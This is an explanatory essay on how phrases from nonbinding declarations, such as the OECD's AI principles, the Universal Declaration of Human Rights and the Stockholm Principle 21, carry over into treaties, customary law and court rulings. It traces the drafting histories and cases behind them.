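# How wording in early nonbinding AI principles becomes the reference point for later binding law

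## Binding and nonbinding texts, and how words pass between them

Governments often set out principles in documents that create no legal obligations, and lawmakers sometimes reuse the wording years later in binding laws. The definition of an "AI system" is a recent example. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a nonbinding set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Since a 2023 revision, its definition has covered any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Article 3* page has the same words in the definition from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, though the part about autonomy comes at a different point. Companies that sell software in the EU now have legal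 duties that depend on whether a product fits this wording.

Binding law consists of treaties in force, statutes, regulations and customary international law, and breaching it has legal consequences. Nonbinding texts are declarations, recommendations, guidelines and voluntary commitments that create no legal obligation by themselves. Lawyers often call them soft law, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places hard and soft law on a continuum. The words of a nonbinding text gain legal force only if someone with the power to make or apply law adopts them.

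### What each kind of text can oblige anyone to do

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. A state consents to a treaty by a formal act such as ratification, which in many countries needs a vote of the legislature. Once the treaty is in force, the state must perform it in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). States that never consented generally have no obligations under it.

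Statutes are laws that a legislature passes, and they bind people and companies as well as officials. Government agencies add regulations under powers that a statute gives them. In the EU, "regulation" more broadly means a law that applies directly in every member state, as the AI Act does. Courts make the final decision on what such laws mean. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how the Commission reads the AI Act's definition, but the guidelines are nonbinding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

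Customary international law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The usual test comes from the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old, and states must follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation rather than habit. These two elements must be proved separately. A state can stay outside an emerging rule only by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming. International courts often state what custom requires. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, does so in judgments, which bind the states in the case, and in advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from international bodies and are authoritative but not binding.

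Declarations usually come from a conference of states or from the UN General Assembly. Recommendations come from international organisations, some of which can also make binding rules. An OECD Decision, for example, binds every member that did not abstain from the vote, whereas an OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to fulfil. Companies also make voluntary commitments, alone or at a government's invitation.

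In a 2024 report to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts on the development of international law, the French jurist Mathias Forteau found it undisputed that a state incurs no legal responsibility for breaking a nonbinding agreement. The other side may retaliate in ways that are lawful anyway, such as cutting back cooperation, but it may not suspend its own legal duties in return. Individuals can also lose out. When the United Kingdom arranged in 2022 to send asylum seekers to Rwanda under a nonbinding memorandum, the UN refugee agency objected that they would have no enforceable rights under it.

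A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" as a treaty. The Commission is drafting conclusions on the subject, and in June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee explained that the test is what the participants intended, judged case by case (Fife, 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). An express statement that a text is nonbinding is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend to be bound, though other clauses may contradict it.

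A single document can also contain both binding and nonbinding provisions. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two codes of conduct on maritime crime that are expressly nonbinding except for one provision each. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) point out in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that its article on national emission targets uses "should" where a binding duty would use "shall". The US government insisted on a nonbinding pledge, which spared it a vote in Congress.

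### Why governments choose nonbinding texts

One reason nonbinding texts often come first is that states can agree on them faster than on treaties. The OECD's expert group on AI began meeting in September 2018, and ministers adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. An OECD committee approved a draft update to the definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later. States finished negotiating the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 23 May 1969, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

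Much of that delay comes from ratification, which has become close to impossible in some countries. Bradley and colleagues count about 23 treaties a year sent to the US Senate under President Clinton and about five a year under President Obama. When members of Congress asked in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". A nonbinding agreement does not need a Senate vote. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review of such an agreement as an exchange of emails, in which the lawyers might ask the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

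Nonbinding texts also leave states room to disagree and to reconsider. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists fast-moving technology and politically sensitive topics among the areas where negotiators prefer them, and adds that states may take more risks in a text they regard as a starting point. Negotiators can soften a commitment further with qualifiers, which are words or clauses that limit it. Under the OECD Recommendation, developers and users of AI should give people plain information about how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful", and the phrase "as appropriate" recurs throughout the document. A government that still dislikes a sentence can make an interpretive statement, a formal declaration of how it understands the text it is accepting.

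Governments have less reason to count on one another's nonbinding commitments, because no court will enforce them and leaving is easier than leaving a treaty. For the same reason, diplomats may accept a phrase they would have fought over in a treaty, and a legislator who borrows it ten years later gets language that nobody tested with enforcement in mind. Some diplomats foresee this and fight over the declaration as if it were a treaty.

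### Five things that can happen to a phrase

Suppose a group of states adopts a nonbinding declaration on dams that includes the sentence "Dam operators should give people downstream timely warning before releasing water."

Lawmakers may reuse a phrase from a nonbinding text in a binding one, word for word or nearly so, which is called carry-over. For example, a nonbinding text might say that dam operators "should give people downstream timely warning before releasing water", and a later treaty might provide that "each Party shall require dam operators to give people downstream timely warning before releasing water". The treaty changes "should" to "shall" and places the duty on states. A court may one day have to decide how early a warning must come to be timely.

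Drafters may instead use incorporation by reference, in which a binding text gives legal effect to another document by naming it rather than repeating its words. For example, a statute might oblige every operator to "comply with the warning provisions of the Declaration on Dams". They must then decide whether later revisions of the declaration will also change the law. Something similar happened with the Iran deal, which was nonbinding when governments concluded it in July 2015. The UN Security Council then incorporated it by reference into the resolution that ended international sanctions on Iran.

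Interpretive use needs no new legislation, because a court or agency reads an existing binding rule in the light of a nonbinding text. Where a statute requires only "reasonable care", for example, a judge might cite the declaration in ruling against an operator who opened the gates unannounced. Forteau's report notes that nonbinding agreements can also count in interpreting treaties under the main rule, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which gives them more weight than a treaty's drafting history has under Article 32.

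Rules develop more slowly through custom. States might give such warnings for decades, and protest a neighbour's failure to do so as a breach of law, before a court held that every state had a duty to give them, even without a treaty. Under the General Assembly's conclusions, a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can be evidence of one or help one to develop. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* adds that states may agree that a rule exists and still dispute whether a particular formulation corresponds to it exactly. A declaration can therefore contribute to a customary rule without supplying its exact wording.

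The last possibility is that the binding law reverses the earlier wording or omits it. The eventual treaty on dams might allow operators to release water "without prior notice", or it might contain no clause on warnings. The five outcomes can coexist, since lawmakers in one country can copy a phrase that lawmakers in another drop.

### What counts as evidence of influence

Matching words are easy to find, but they do not prove that one text borrowed from another. Two drafters may have drawn on the same older source, or on common legal phrases such as "appropriate measures" and "timely". A long, unusual phrase is better evidence than a short, ordinary one, but even a long match does not show who borrowed from whom. In its 2023 revision, the OECD changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly for "alignment with other international processes", so the language it now shares with the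 EU could have come partly from each.

Drafting records, including successive drafts, minutes and committee reports, can settle such questions. Fife's statement to the International Law Commission, for example, shows how the committee chose its wording. The committee wrote "participants" instead of "parties" to avoid treaty vocabulary. It modeled the structure of its definition of a nonbinding agreement on the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty, so here the borrowing went from binding law to a nonbinding text. It chose "normally sufficient" partly because the Commission had already used the phrase in draft articles on diplomatic couriers, a connection readers could not have guessed from the phrase alone. Records have gaps, however, because delegates do much of their bargaining informally and write little of it down.

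An explicit citation is firmer evidence of borrowing, provided that it is attached to the words in question. Preambles often cite other texts as a courtesy. The OECD Recommendation opens with a reference to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which shows that the governments wanted to honour that document but is very little evidence of where their own phrases came from. The AI Act falls in between. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, the EU's lawmakers wanted their definition of an AI system to be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", but they did not name the OECD there.

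Claims that one text influenced another are often about ideas rather than wording. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group produced in 2019. That could be right even if no phrase from the guidelines survived in the Act. Legislators can also copy a sentence exactly from an earlier text for a rule they would have enacted anyway, so that the text shapes the law's wording but not its policy.

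### Why older fields, and why failures

There are many nonbinding texts on AI. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 from national authorities. But few AI texts are old enough for courts to have used them or for states to have built a practice around them. Human rights, environmental protection, nuclear safety, food standards and Indigenous rights have declarations and codes that go back decades, and their published drafts, recorded votes and judgments make it possible to trace a phrase from one document to the next.

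Studying only famous successes would give a false picture, because anyone who starts from a treaty and works backwards will nearly always find a declaration that resembles it. Working forwards from declarations also turns up wording that later lawmakers reversed and wording that never became law. Comparing these cases with the successes is the only way to find out whether the words made a difference. Even a mixed set of cases cannot show how often a phrase enters binding law. Bradley and colleagues collected more than three thousand nonbinding agreements of the United States alone, and describe most of the joint statements that governments issue after meetings as "not particularly momentous".

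## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that followed

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against, and eight abstained: six communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The subjects of its 30 articles include liberty, fair trial, property, asylum, work and schooling. It does not include a right to a healthy environment, which appeared only in later declarations. In 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. These turned most of the Declaration's articles into binding law for the states that ratified the treaties.

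### A declaration first

The UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of 18 governments chaired by the US representative, Eleanor Roosevelt, did the drafting. *Annotations on the text of the draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1955), a drafting history that the Secretary-General wrote for governments, describes how the Commission's drafting committee split in June 1947 over whether to begin with a declaration or a convention. Those who preferred a declaration agreed that a convention should accompany or follow it, so the committee started on both. The declaration would set out general principles, and the convention would define specific rights and their limits. By June 1948 the Commission had finished redrafting the declaration but had run out of time for the convention. When the General Assembly adopted the Declaration that December, it asked for a draft covenant as a matter of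 priority.

The day before the Assembly voted on the Universal Declaration, Roosevelt told the delegates, "It is not a treaty; it is not an international agreement" (*On the Adoption of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, 1948). The following March, Roosevelt told a New York audience that the Declaration had no binding legal value but was a preparation for the covenant to come (*Making Human Rights Come Alive*, 1949).

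Some opponents expected the declaration to have consequences even though it was nonbinding. Officials of the American Bar Association argued that even the declaration threatened US sovereignty, states' rights and capitalism, according to The Christian Century, an American magazine, and the association's president called the draft "dangerous" and "revolutionary".

### What happened to four articles

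The table compares four articles of the Declaration with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The other Covenant has no article on any of these subjects.

| Subject | Declaration, 1948 | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | Article 5 bans "torture or to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" | Article 7 repeats the sentence and adds a ban on medical or scientific experiments without free consent |
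| Arrest | Article 9, in full: "No one shall be subjected to arbitrary arrest, detention or exile" | Article 9 bans arbitrary arrest and detention, then adds rules on legal grounds, reasons, judges and compensation |
| Property | Article 17 gives everyone the right to own property and bans taking it "arbitrarily" | No article |
| Asylum | Article 14 gives everyone the right "to seek and to enjoy in other countries asylum from persecution" | No article |

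The drafters disagreed about how much to copy from the Declaration. One group wanted brief, general clauses that would suit every legal system and leave the details to national legislation. The other argued that the covenants "should not be a second edition" of the Declaration, because a treaty that promised a fair hearing without listing minimum guarantees would add little to what governments had already proclaimed. According to the United Nations annotations, both groups influenced the result, which is why some articles are one sentence long and others several paragraphs.

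The torture clause was probably easy to copy because it is a flat prohibition, with no exceptions to define. Arrest was harder to address because every government arrests people. Delegates suggested about thirty limitations on the right to liberty. Advocates of short clauses argued instead for forbidding "arbitrary" arrest, with the word understood to mean both "illegal" and "unjust". The final article keeps the word and adds safeguards. The authorities must act on grounds and by procedures laid down in law, give reasons, and bring the prisoner promptly before a judge. The victim of an unlawful arrest has "an enforceable right to compensation".

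The Covenants also open with a statement from the Declaration's preamble, that recognition of human dignity and equal rights is "the foundation of freedom, justice and peace in the world". The annotations confirm that the drafters took the clause from there.

### Why the right to property fell out

According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Tenth Session* (1954), no member opposed a property article in principle. The Commission had still postponed the subject three years in a row. In 1954 France withdrew an earlier draft, and the United States proposed the Declaration's wording with an introductory phrase in which states would "recognize" the right. Supporters pointed out that the Commission had already reused the Declaration's wording on food, clothing and housing. They argued that a broad text was compatible with all legal systems and had the best chance of a majority,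 whereas a more precise one would bring out the differences between political systems.

Several members still wanted more precise wording. Egypt, India and Lebanon proposed making ownership subject to national law and letting states expropriate property for public need, with "such compensation as may be prescribed". Some delegates thought compensation might be nominal in exceptional circumstances, while others insisted that it must always be fair. Chile preferred to protect only as much private property as a decent life requires, wording from another nonbinding text, the inter-American declaration of 1948.

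Some delegates now objected that the word "arbitrarily", which had caused no lasting difficulty in the Declaration, was too vague, especially in international law. The Philippines proposed "arbitrarily or unlawfully". Poland proposed "arbitrarily, that is to say, unlawfully", which would have let a government take whatever its own legislation allowed.

Eight of the governments then wrote a compromise that replaced "arbitrarily" with "without due process of law", and the Commission voted on it piece by piece. The sentence recognising the right to own property passed by 17 votes to none, with one abstention. Almost all the votes on its limits were close. An American amendment to permit only "reasonable" limitations failed by 7 votes to 6, as did another requiring "just" compensation. France wanted compensation to follow "the general principles of international law", but the Commission rejected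 those words by 8 votes to 7. The Commission then rejected the compromise as a whole by 7 votes to 6, with five abstentions. It adjourned the subject without setting a date to resume it and never voted on the Declaration's own wording.

*The Right to Property in Global Human Rights Law*, an essay on a libertarian website, says that communist and Latin American countries, whose constitutions protected only personal property, resisted a broader right. It says Western states overcame this resistance in the nonbinding Declaration but not in the binding Covenant. The 1954 record supports this in part, but the members argued mainly over the terms of expropriation, and one changed vote would have saved the compromise. The Covenants do list "property" among the grounds on which states may not discriminate, so a word search would wrongly suggest that the right to property carried over from the Declaration.

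The General Assembly could have reversed the 1954 decision by adding to the Commission's drafts. Those drafts also left out the Declaration's protection of authors' interests in their work, part of Article 27. In 1957 the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, added that protection to the economic and social Covenant during what a United Nations (2000) paper calls a "remarkably inconsequential debate". The Assembly never did the same for property. Asylum was on the Commission's agenda for 1954, but the Commission deferred it without discussion, along with a dozen other items. In 1967, a year after completing the Covenants, the Assembly adopted a Declaration on Territorial Asylum, which, like the Universal Declaration, was nonbinding.

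### How self-determination came in

The Universal Declaration has no article on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status, but the right is in Article 1 of both Covenants. The Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights to study the subject in 1950. In its 1951–52 session, the Assembly prescribed the words "All peoples shall have the right of self-determination" and required the article to oblige states with colonies to promote the right in those colonies. The Commission drafted the article in 1952 and placed it first.

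Opponents pointed out that the UN Charter, a binding treaty, refers to the "principle" of self-determination, not a right. They said the term could mean anything from local autonomy to secession and that nobody had defined a "people". Some suggested a separate declaration or a mention in the preamble instead. Supporters answered that individuals cannot be free if their people is not. They added that the Assembly had already recognised the right in a nonbinding resolution, so the next step was a binding article in which states promised to respect it.

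The Commission rejected two qualifiers. The first would have required states to promote self-determination "in accordance with constitutional processes", and members feared that a colonial power could then insist on amending its own constitution first. The second called for "proper regard for the rights of other States and peoples", which critics thought would let lesser interests block a basic right.

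The Commission's draft gave peoples "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources", and some delegates warned that this would sanction the confiscation of foreign property. The clause also affected the property debate, where some members opposed the French wording on compensation because they feared it would weaken peoples' control of their resources. The final Article 1 of both United Nations Covenants omits "permanent sovereignty" and adds a qualifier. Peoples may "freely dispose" of their resources "without prejudice to any obligations arising out of international economic co-operation" and international law. The opening of the article survived almost unchanged, and decades later the nonbinding Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples reused its wording.

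### Why the Covenants took eighteen years

In December 1951 a delegate warned the Third Committee of a "long delay" unless working methods improved, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly 6th session 3rd Committee 360th meeting* (1951). The Commission had missed its deadline that year and had not revised the first eighteen articles. It finished its drafts in April 1954, but the Assembly took another twelve and a half years to adopt the treaties.

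Much of the early delay came from the Assembly changing its mind about whether to write one covenant or two. The Commission's 1950 draft covered only civil and political rights. The Assembly decided that year to add economic, social and cultural rights to the same covenant, but in 1952 it ordered two covenants instead. Supporters of two covenants argued that courts could enforce a right such as freedom from torture at once, while states could secure a right such as education only gradually. The change required new drafts, and the Commission then rejected proposals to ask the Assembly to reconsider.

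Enforcement was just as contentious. Several governments held that any international supervision would violate the Charter's protection of domestic affairs. Others regarded enforcement as the heart of the project, since the Declaration already existed and a treaty without machinery would be worth little more. The Commission settled on a committee that could hear complaints by one state against another, together with periodic reports by governments. It declined to let individuals petition, a question on which its members had once been evenly divided. (The Assembly eventually put individual petitions into a separate protocol that states could choose to join.)

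Delegates also had to decide whether the treaties would apply in colonies, whether a federal government had to answer for its states or provinces, and which reservations a country could attach when it ratified. Nobody had needed to settle these questions in 1948, because a declaration imposes no legal duties. After 1954 the Assembly also invited amendments from every government and then considered the drafts article by article.

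The United Nations adopted the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in 1966, but it took effect only on 23 March 1976, more than 27 years after the Declaration.

### The quicker European route

Western European governments moved much faster. The members of the Council of Europe, founded in 1949, signed the European Convention on Human Rights in Rome on 4 November 1950, less than two years after the Declaration. The Convention's preamble cites the Declaration and presents the Convention as a first step towards enforcing "certain of the rights" in it. The work went faster partly because the Convention contains mostly civil and political rights, and its drafters came from a small group of states with similar political systems. It entered into force in 1953, while the Commission on Human Rights was still working on its drafts.

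Property was also too contentious for the Convention of 1950, but the Europeans added it in a protocol of March 1952. The protocol does not use the Declaration's sentences. It protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions and lets a state take them in the public interest, under conditions set by law and "by the general principles of international law". It does not mention compensation. France proposed nearly the same phrase to the Commission on Human Rights two years later and lost by one vote. Treaties in the Americas (1969) and Africa (1981) later included both property and asylum, so the two rights left out of the worldwide Covenants became binding in some regions.

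### The Declaration in court

The Declaration's drafters expected its legal effect to come through the Covenants. Judges have also used it as evidence of customary international law, though American courts have disagreed about the limits of this use.

In 1976 Joel Filartiga, a Paraguayan doctor who opposed the government, lost his 17-year-old son. The family alleged that Americo Pena, a police chief, had tortured the boy to death. Filartiga's daughter Dolly later found Pena living in Brooklyn and sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 US law that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the law of nations did not cover how a state treats its own citizens.

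The federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision. In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala* (1980), Judge Kaufman held that freedom from torture had become customary law, "as evidenced and defined by" the Universal Declaration. Kaufman also relied on treaties that use the same sentence and on a survey that found bans on torture in the constitutions of more than fifty-five countries, including Paraguay. In the State Department's experience, governments accused of torture deny it and never claim a right to it.

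Kaufman also read the Declaration as a specification of the human rights that UN members had promised to promote in the Charter. Roosevelt had suggested a milder version of this before the Declaration existed, when she hoped it would set standards to guide the UN's own work under the Charter (UN Commission on Human Rights, *Eleanor Roosevelt's Statement on the Purpose of the Declaration of Human Rights*, 1948).

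In 2004 the US Supreme Court dealt with a weaker claim in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*. US drug agents had arranged the abduction of Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, and he sued one of his abductors, calling the seizure an arbitrary arrest. The Court answered that the Declaration "does not of its own force impose obligations", and quoted Roosevelt in support. The Covenant did bind the United States, but the government had ratified it on the understanding that it would create no rights enforceable in federal courts. Alvarez-Machain therefore could not sue under either the Declaration's single sentence on arbitrary arrest or the Covenant's article, which drafters had spent years making precise.

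Alvarez-Machain's remaining argument was that customary law prohibited any detention that local law did not authorise. The Court accepted that many countries recognise a norm against arbitrary detention, but only "at a high level of generality". It held that an illegal detention of less than a day, followed by a prompt court appearance, broke no rule definite enough to support a lawsuit. Delegates had complained in 1954 that "arbitrarily" had no precise meaning in international law, and the same vagueness weakened this claim fifty years later. The judgment does not overturn *Filartiga*. In one footnote, the Court quotes the *Filartiga* court's remark that a ban on torture binds states even though many violate it, and in another it concedes that the Declaration has had "substantial indirect effect on international law".

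National constitutions have given the Declaration a more direct role. Spain's 1978 constitution, for example, requires judges to interpret fundamental rights in conformity with the Declaration. Hannum (1996), in *The Status of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, surveyed its use in national and international law and concluded that it remained the primary source of global human rights standards.

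Courts and lawyers still disagree about how much of the Declaration has become customary law. The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, concluded in 1994 that "many if not all" of its rights were widely recognised as customary rules. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights went further, holding that the Declaration as a whole "has attained the status of customary international law". Taken literally, the court's holding includes property and asylum, the two rights that governments left out of both Covenants. The association's more cautious wording fits the drafting history better.

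## The 1972 Stockholm Declaration and the duty not to harm other states

The United Nations held its first conference on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972. The 114 participating states adopted a declaration of 26 principles, of which Principle 21 has had the most influence on law. It gives states a "sovereign right to exploit their own resources" according to their own environmental policies, and a responsibility to ensure that activities "within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

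Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Stockholm Declaration is nonbinding. The General Assembly noted it "with satisfaction" in December 1972 by 112 votes to none. The ten abstentions came from South Africa, which objected to a sentence condemning apartheid, and from the Soviet bloc, which had boycotted the conference because East Germany could not attend. Since then, two treaties have reused the wording of Principle 21, and its second half, the duty not to harm other states, has become customary international law.

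### How the two halves came together

States' sovereign right over their natural resources came from the same resolutions that had shaped the self-determination article of the human rights Covenants. *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment* (Sohn, 1973) traces it through General Assembly texts on "permanent sovereignty" over natural resources, including a detailed resolution of 1962. When the UN Secretary-General sent governments a questionnaire about the planned declaration in 1970, he suggested including the principle. Canada replied with a list that paired each state's right to dispose of its resources with a ban on using its territory in ways that damaged the environment elsewhere.

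A working group of 27 states wrote the drafts of the declaration. The first, in 1971, affirmed each state's "inalienable sovereignty over its natural resources" in the preamble and put the duty not to damage the environment abroad in a separate principle. Some members wanted to put sovereignty in its environmental context, while others argued that nobody could place conditions on its exercise. One delegation, probably Canada's, proposed that states should have sovereignty over their environment as well as their resources, so that they could defend it against pollution from outside. Opponents replied that an environment has no clear borders and that each state would be free to decide how far its own extended.

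At the group's second session, states proposed two rival ways of combining the two ideas. Australia proposed a duty to prevent damage abroad and mentioned the sovereign right only in passing. Brazil, Egypt and Yugoslavia put the right first and limited it by the need to avoid harm beyond a state's borders. Costa Rica and Zambia joined them, and the group accepted the five countries' version after cutting "environmental policies, standards and criteria" to "environmental policies". The second half of the accepted text matches a Canadian proposal from the same session almost word for word, including the phrase "jurisdiction or control", so the principle probably combines the developing countries' opening with Canada's ending.

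Several governments tried to change the text at Stockholm, but none succeeded. Brazil wanted to delete the opening reference to the UN Charter and international law, which restricted the sovereign right, and to restore "standards and criteria". Nine African countries wanted to add a right to control resources. The United States asked for a clarification. The conference's working group refused all these requests. Sohn attributes this to a consensus so fragile that the group turned down amendments of a kind it accepted for other principles. The United States then made an interpretive statement that nothing in the principle reduced states' existing obligations to prevent environmental damage. Turkey entered a reservation, according to the working group's report (United Nations 1972, annex).

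Sohn thought the first half of Principle 21 came close to asserting unlimited sovereignty over the environment, and that many governments accepted it to secure the second half. They were much less willing to pay for damage. Canada proposed that every state should compensate for environmental damage caused by activities in its territory, but other governments feared this would make them liable even when they had not been negligent. Principle 22 therefore obliges states only to cooperate in developing the law on liability further. Governments called for the same thing again in the Rio Declaration twenty years later.

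### One added word

The second UN environment conference met in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) reaffirms the Stockholm Declaration in its preamble, and its Principle 2 repeats Stockholm's Principle 21 with one addition. The Convention on Biological Diversity and the Framework Convention on Climate Change, both opened for signature at Rio, also contain the rule. The table shows how the wording changed.

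| Text | Policies under which states may exploit their resources | Duty towards other states |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Principle 21, 1972 (nonbinding) | "environmental policies" | Ensure that activities "do not cause damage to the environment of other States" |
| Rio Principle 2, 1992 (nonbinding) | "environmental and developmental policies" | Same words |
| Biodiversity Convention, Article 3, 1992 (treaty) | "environmental policies" | Same words |
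| Climate convention, preamble, 1992 (treaty) | "environmental and developmental policies" | Same words |
| International Court of Justice, 1996 (advisory opinion) | Not mentioned | Ensure that activities "respect the environment of other States" |

Shelton (2008), in *Stockholm Declaration (1972) and Rio Declaration (1992)*, links the word "developmental", new in the Rio Declaration, to the main concerns of developing countries, which also obtained a principle on the right to development. They had already rejected a plan for a longer "Earth Charter" because they thought it favoured the environment over development. The new word let a government justify its use of forests or minerals by its plans for growth as well as its environmental policy. But the word applies only to the sovereign right to use resources. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment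 (Stockholm Declaration)*, notes that the duty not to harm other states is worded identically in both declarations, so a government that damages its neighbour's environment cannot claim that the duty contains an exception for development.

The biodiversity treaty states the rule in an article, using the 1972 wording, while the climate treaty uses the 1992 wording but only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties. Diplomats finished both treaties in May 1992, a few weeks before governments adopted the Rio Declaration, so the climate treaty did not take the word "developmental" from an adopted declaration. A committee had already settled the declaration's text that spring, and the word probably entered both documents through the same round of bargaining.

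### The Court's version

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. Some governments had quoted Principle 21 and Rio Principle 2 to argue that both were unlawful. The Court declined to hold that environmental treaties take away a state's right of self-defence, but said that states must consider the environment when they judge whether force is necessary and proportionate. It also declared that states must make sure that activities "within their jurisdiction and control" respect the environment elsewhere, both in other states and in "areas beyond national control". This general obligation, it added, "is now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment".

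The Court did not mention the sovereign right, which the developing countries had fought to put first. It also replaced "do not cause damage to" with the vaguer "respect". It changed "jurisdiction or control" to "jurisdiction and control", which is narrower on a strict reading because both conditions must be met. The Court gave no reasons for these changes, and nothing suggests that it meant the change from "or" to "and" to limit the duty.

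Later cases added a limit that is not in Principle 21. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, the Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities that cause "significant damage" to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must take proper care but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. Principle 21, read literally, covers any damage and gives states the responsibility to "ensure" that none happens.

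### Was the rule already law?

Sceptics can argue that the Declaration changed little because it only restated existing law. The usual example is the Trail Smelter arbitration between Canada and the United States, over fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state has no right to "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that injures another state by fumes, where the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. The Court later treated that judgment as a source of the general principle that a state must not let its territory be used to harm others.

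The drafting history supports the sceptics. Canada's reply to the 1970 questionnaire contains the tribunal's clause about the use of territory, word for word, so the arbitration was one source of the drafts. Canada said after the conference that Principle 21 reflected existing rules, and the United States said much the same in its interpretive statement. Without the Declaration, courts would very probably still have found some duty not to pollute neighbouring states.

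Without Principle 21, courts might have found a narrower duty. According to Handl, some countries at Stockholm still questioned whether the duty was customary law, and Sohn counted only a few international decisions on it. The Trail Smelter tribunal dealt with injury to another state's territory and to people and property there. Principle 21 also protects the high seas and Antarctica, which belong to no state, and Sohn pointed out that the word "control" extends the duty to a state's ships wherever they sail. The Court's 1996 restatement includes both extensions. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court relied on that passage when it rejected the argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm and so does not apply to climate change.

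The law has moved back towards the arbitration on how serious the harm must be. The "significant damage" of 2010 is closer to the tribunal's "serious consequence" than to the unqualified "damage" of Principle 21. The Declaration's wording therefore seems to have affected where the duty applies more than how much harm a state must prevent.

### The deleted duty to inform

The Secretary-General had suggested that states consult each other about planned activities that might cause serious environmental harm, and the United States and Canada proposed their own versions. The working group's first draft included a duty to consult and a right to request consultations alongside Principle 21. Some delegations thought these provisions redundant because the UN Charter already obliged states to cooperate, and others thought they went too far for a declaration meant to inspire.

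By the second session, only a duty to share information was left. Principle 20 of the draft required states to supply "relevant information" on their activities whenever they "believe, or have reason to believe" that others need it to avoid "significant adverse effects" on the environment beyond their borders. At Stockholm, a group of African countries tried to delete the words about belief, which largely let the state carrying out a project judge whether others needed the information. Argentina wanted states to answer requests for information as well. Brazil proposed exempting any state that judged that disclosure might harm its security or economic development.

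The US Department of State's *UN Conference on the Human Environment* (1972), written days after the conference ended, attributed the deadlock largely to "strong opposition of Brazil". Sohn explains that Brazil feared other countries would misuse the principle to obstruct development. On Uruguay's suggestion, the conference deleted the principle and sent it to the General Assembly.

Brazil then took the lead there with its own draft. It recognised that environmental cooperation would be "effectively achieved" if states published technical data on their projects, but added that no state could use such disclosure to "delay or impede" another's development. Canada, Mexico and New Zealand feared that, under this wording, a government could claim to have fulfilled Principle 21 merely by publishing data about a project that went on to pollute its neighbours. New Zealand also predicted endless debates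 about the meaning of "significant" harm, the qualifier the Court later used.

The Assembly dealt with the problem by adopting two resolutions. Resolution 2995 contains a modified version of the duty to inform, and resolution 2996 declares that no resolution adopted at that session could affect Principles 21 and 22. No state voted against either. Sohn suggested that people could treat resolution 2995 "for all practical purposes" as Principle 22A of the Declaration, although the Assembly had agreed not to amend the Declaration.

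The duty to inform other states returned in Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration. States "shall" give "prior and timely notification and relevant information" to states that an activity may affect, and consult them early and in good faith. This is stronger than the draft that failed in 1972 because it drops the words about belief, restores consultation, and has no exemption for development. The phrase "relevant information" appears in both versions, but it is too common to prove that the Rio drafters copied it from draft Principle 20.

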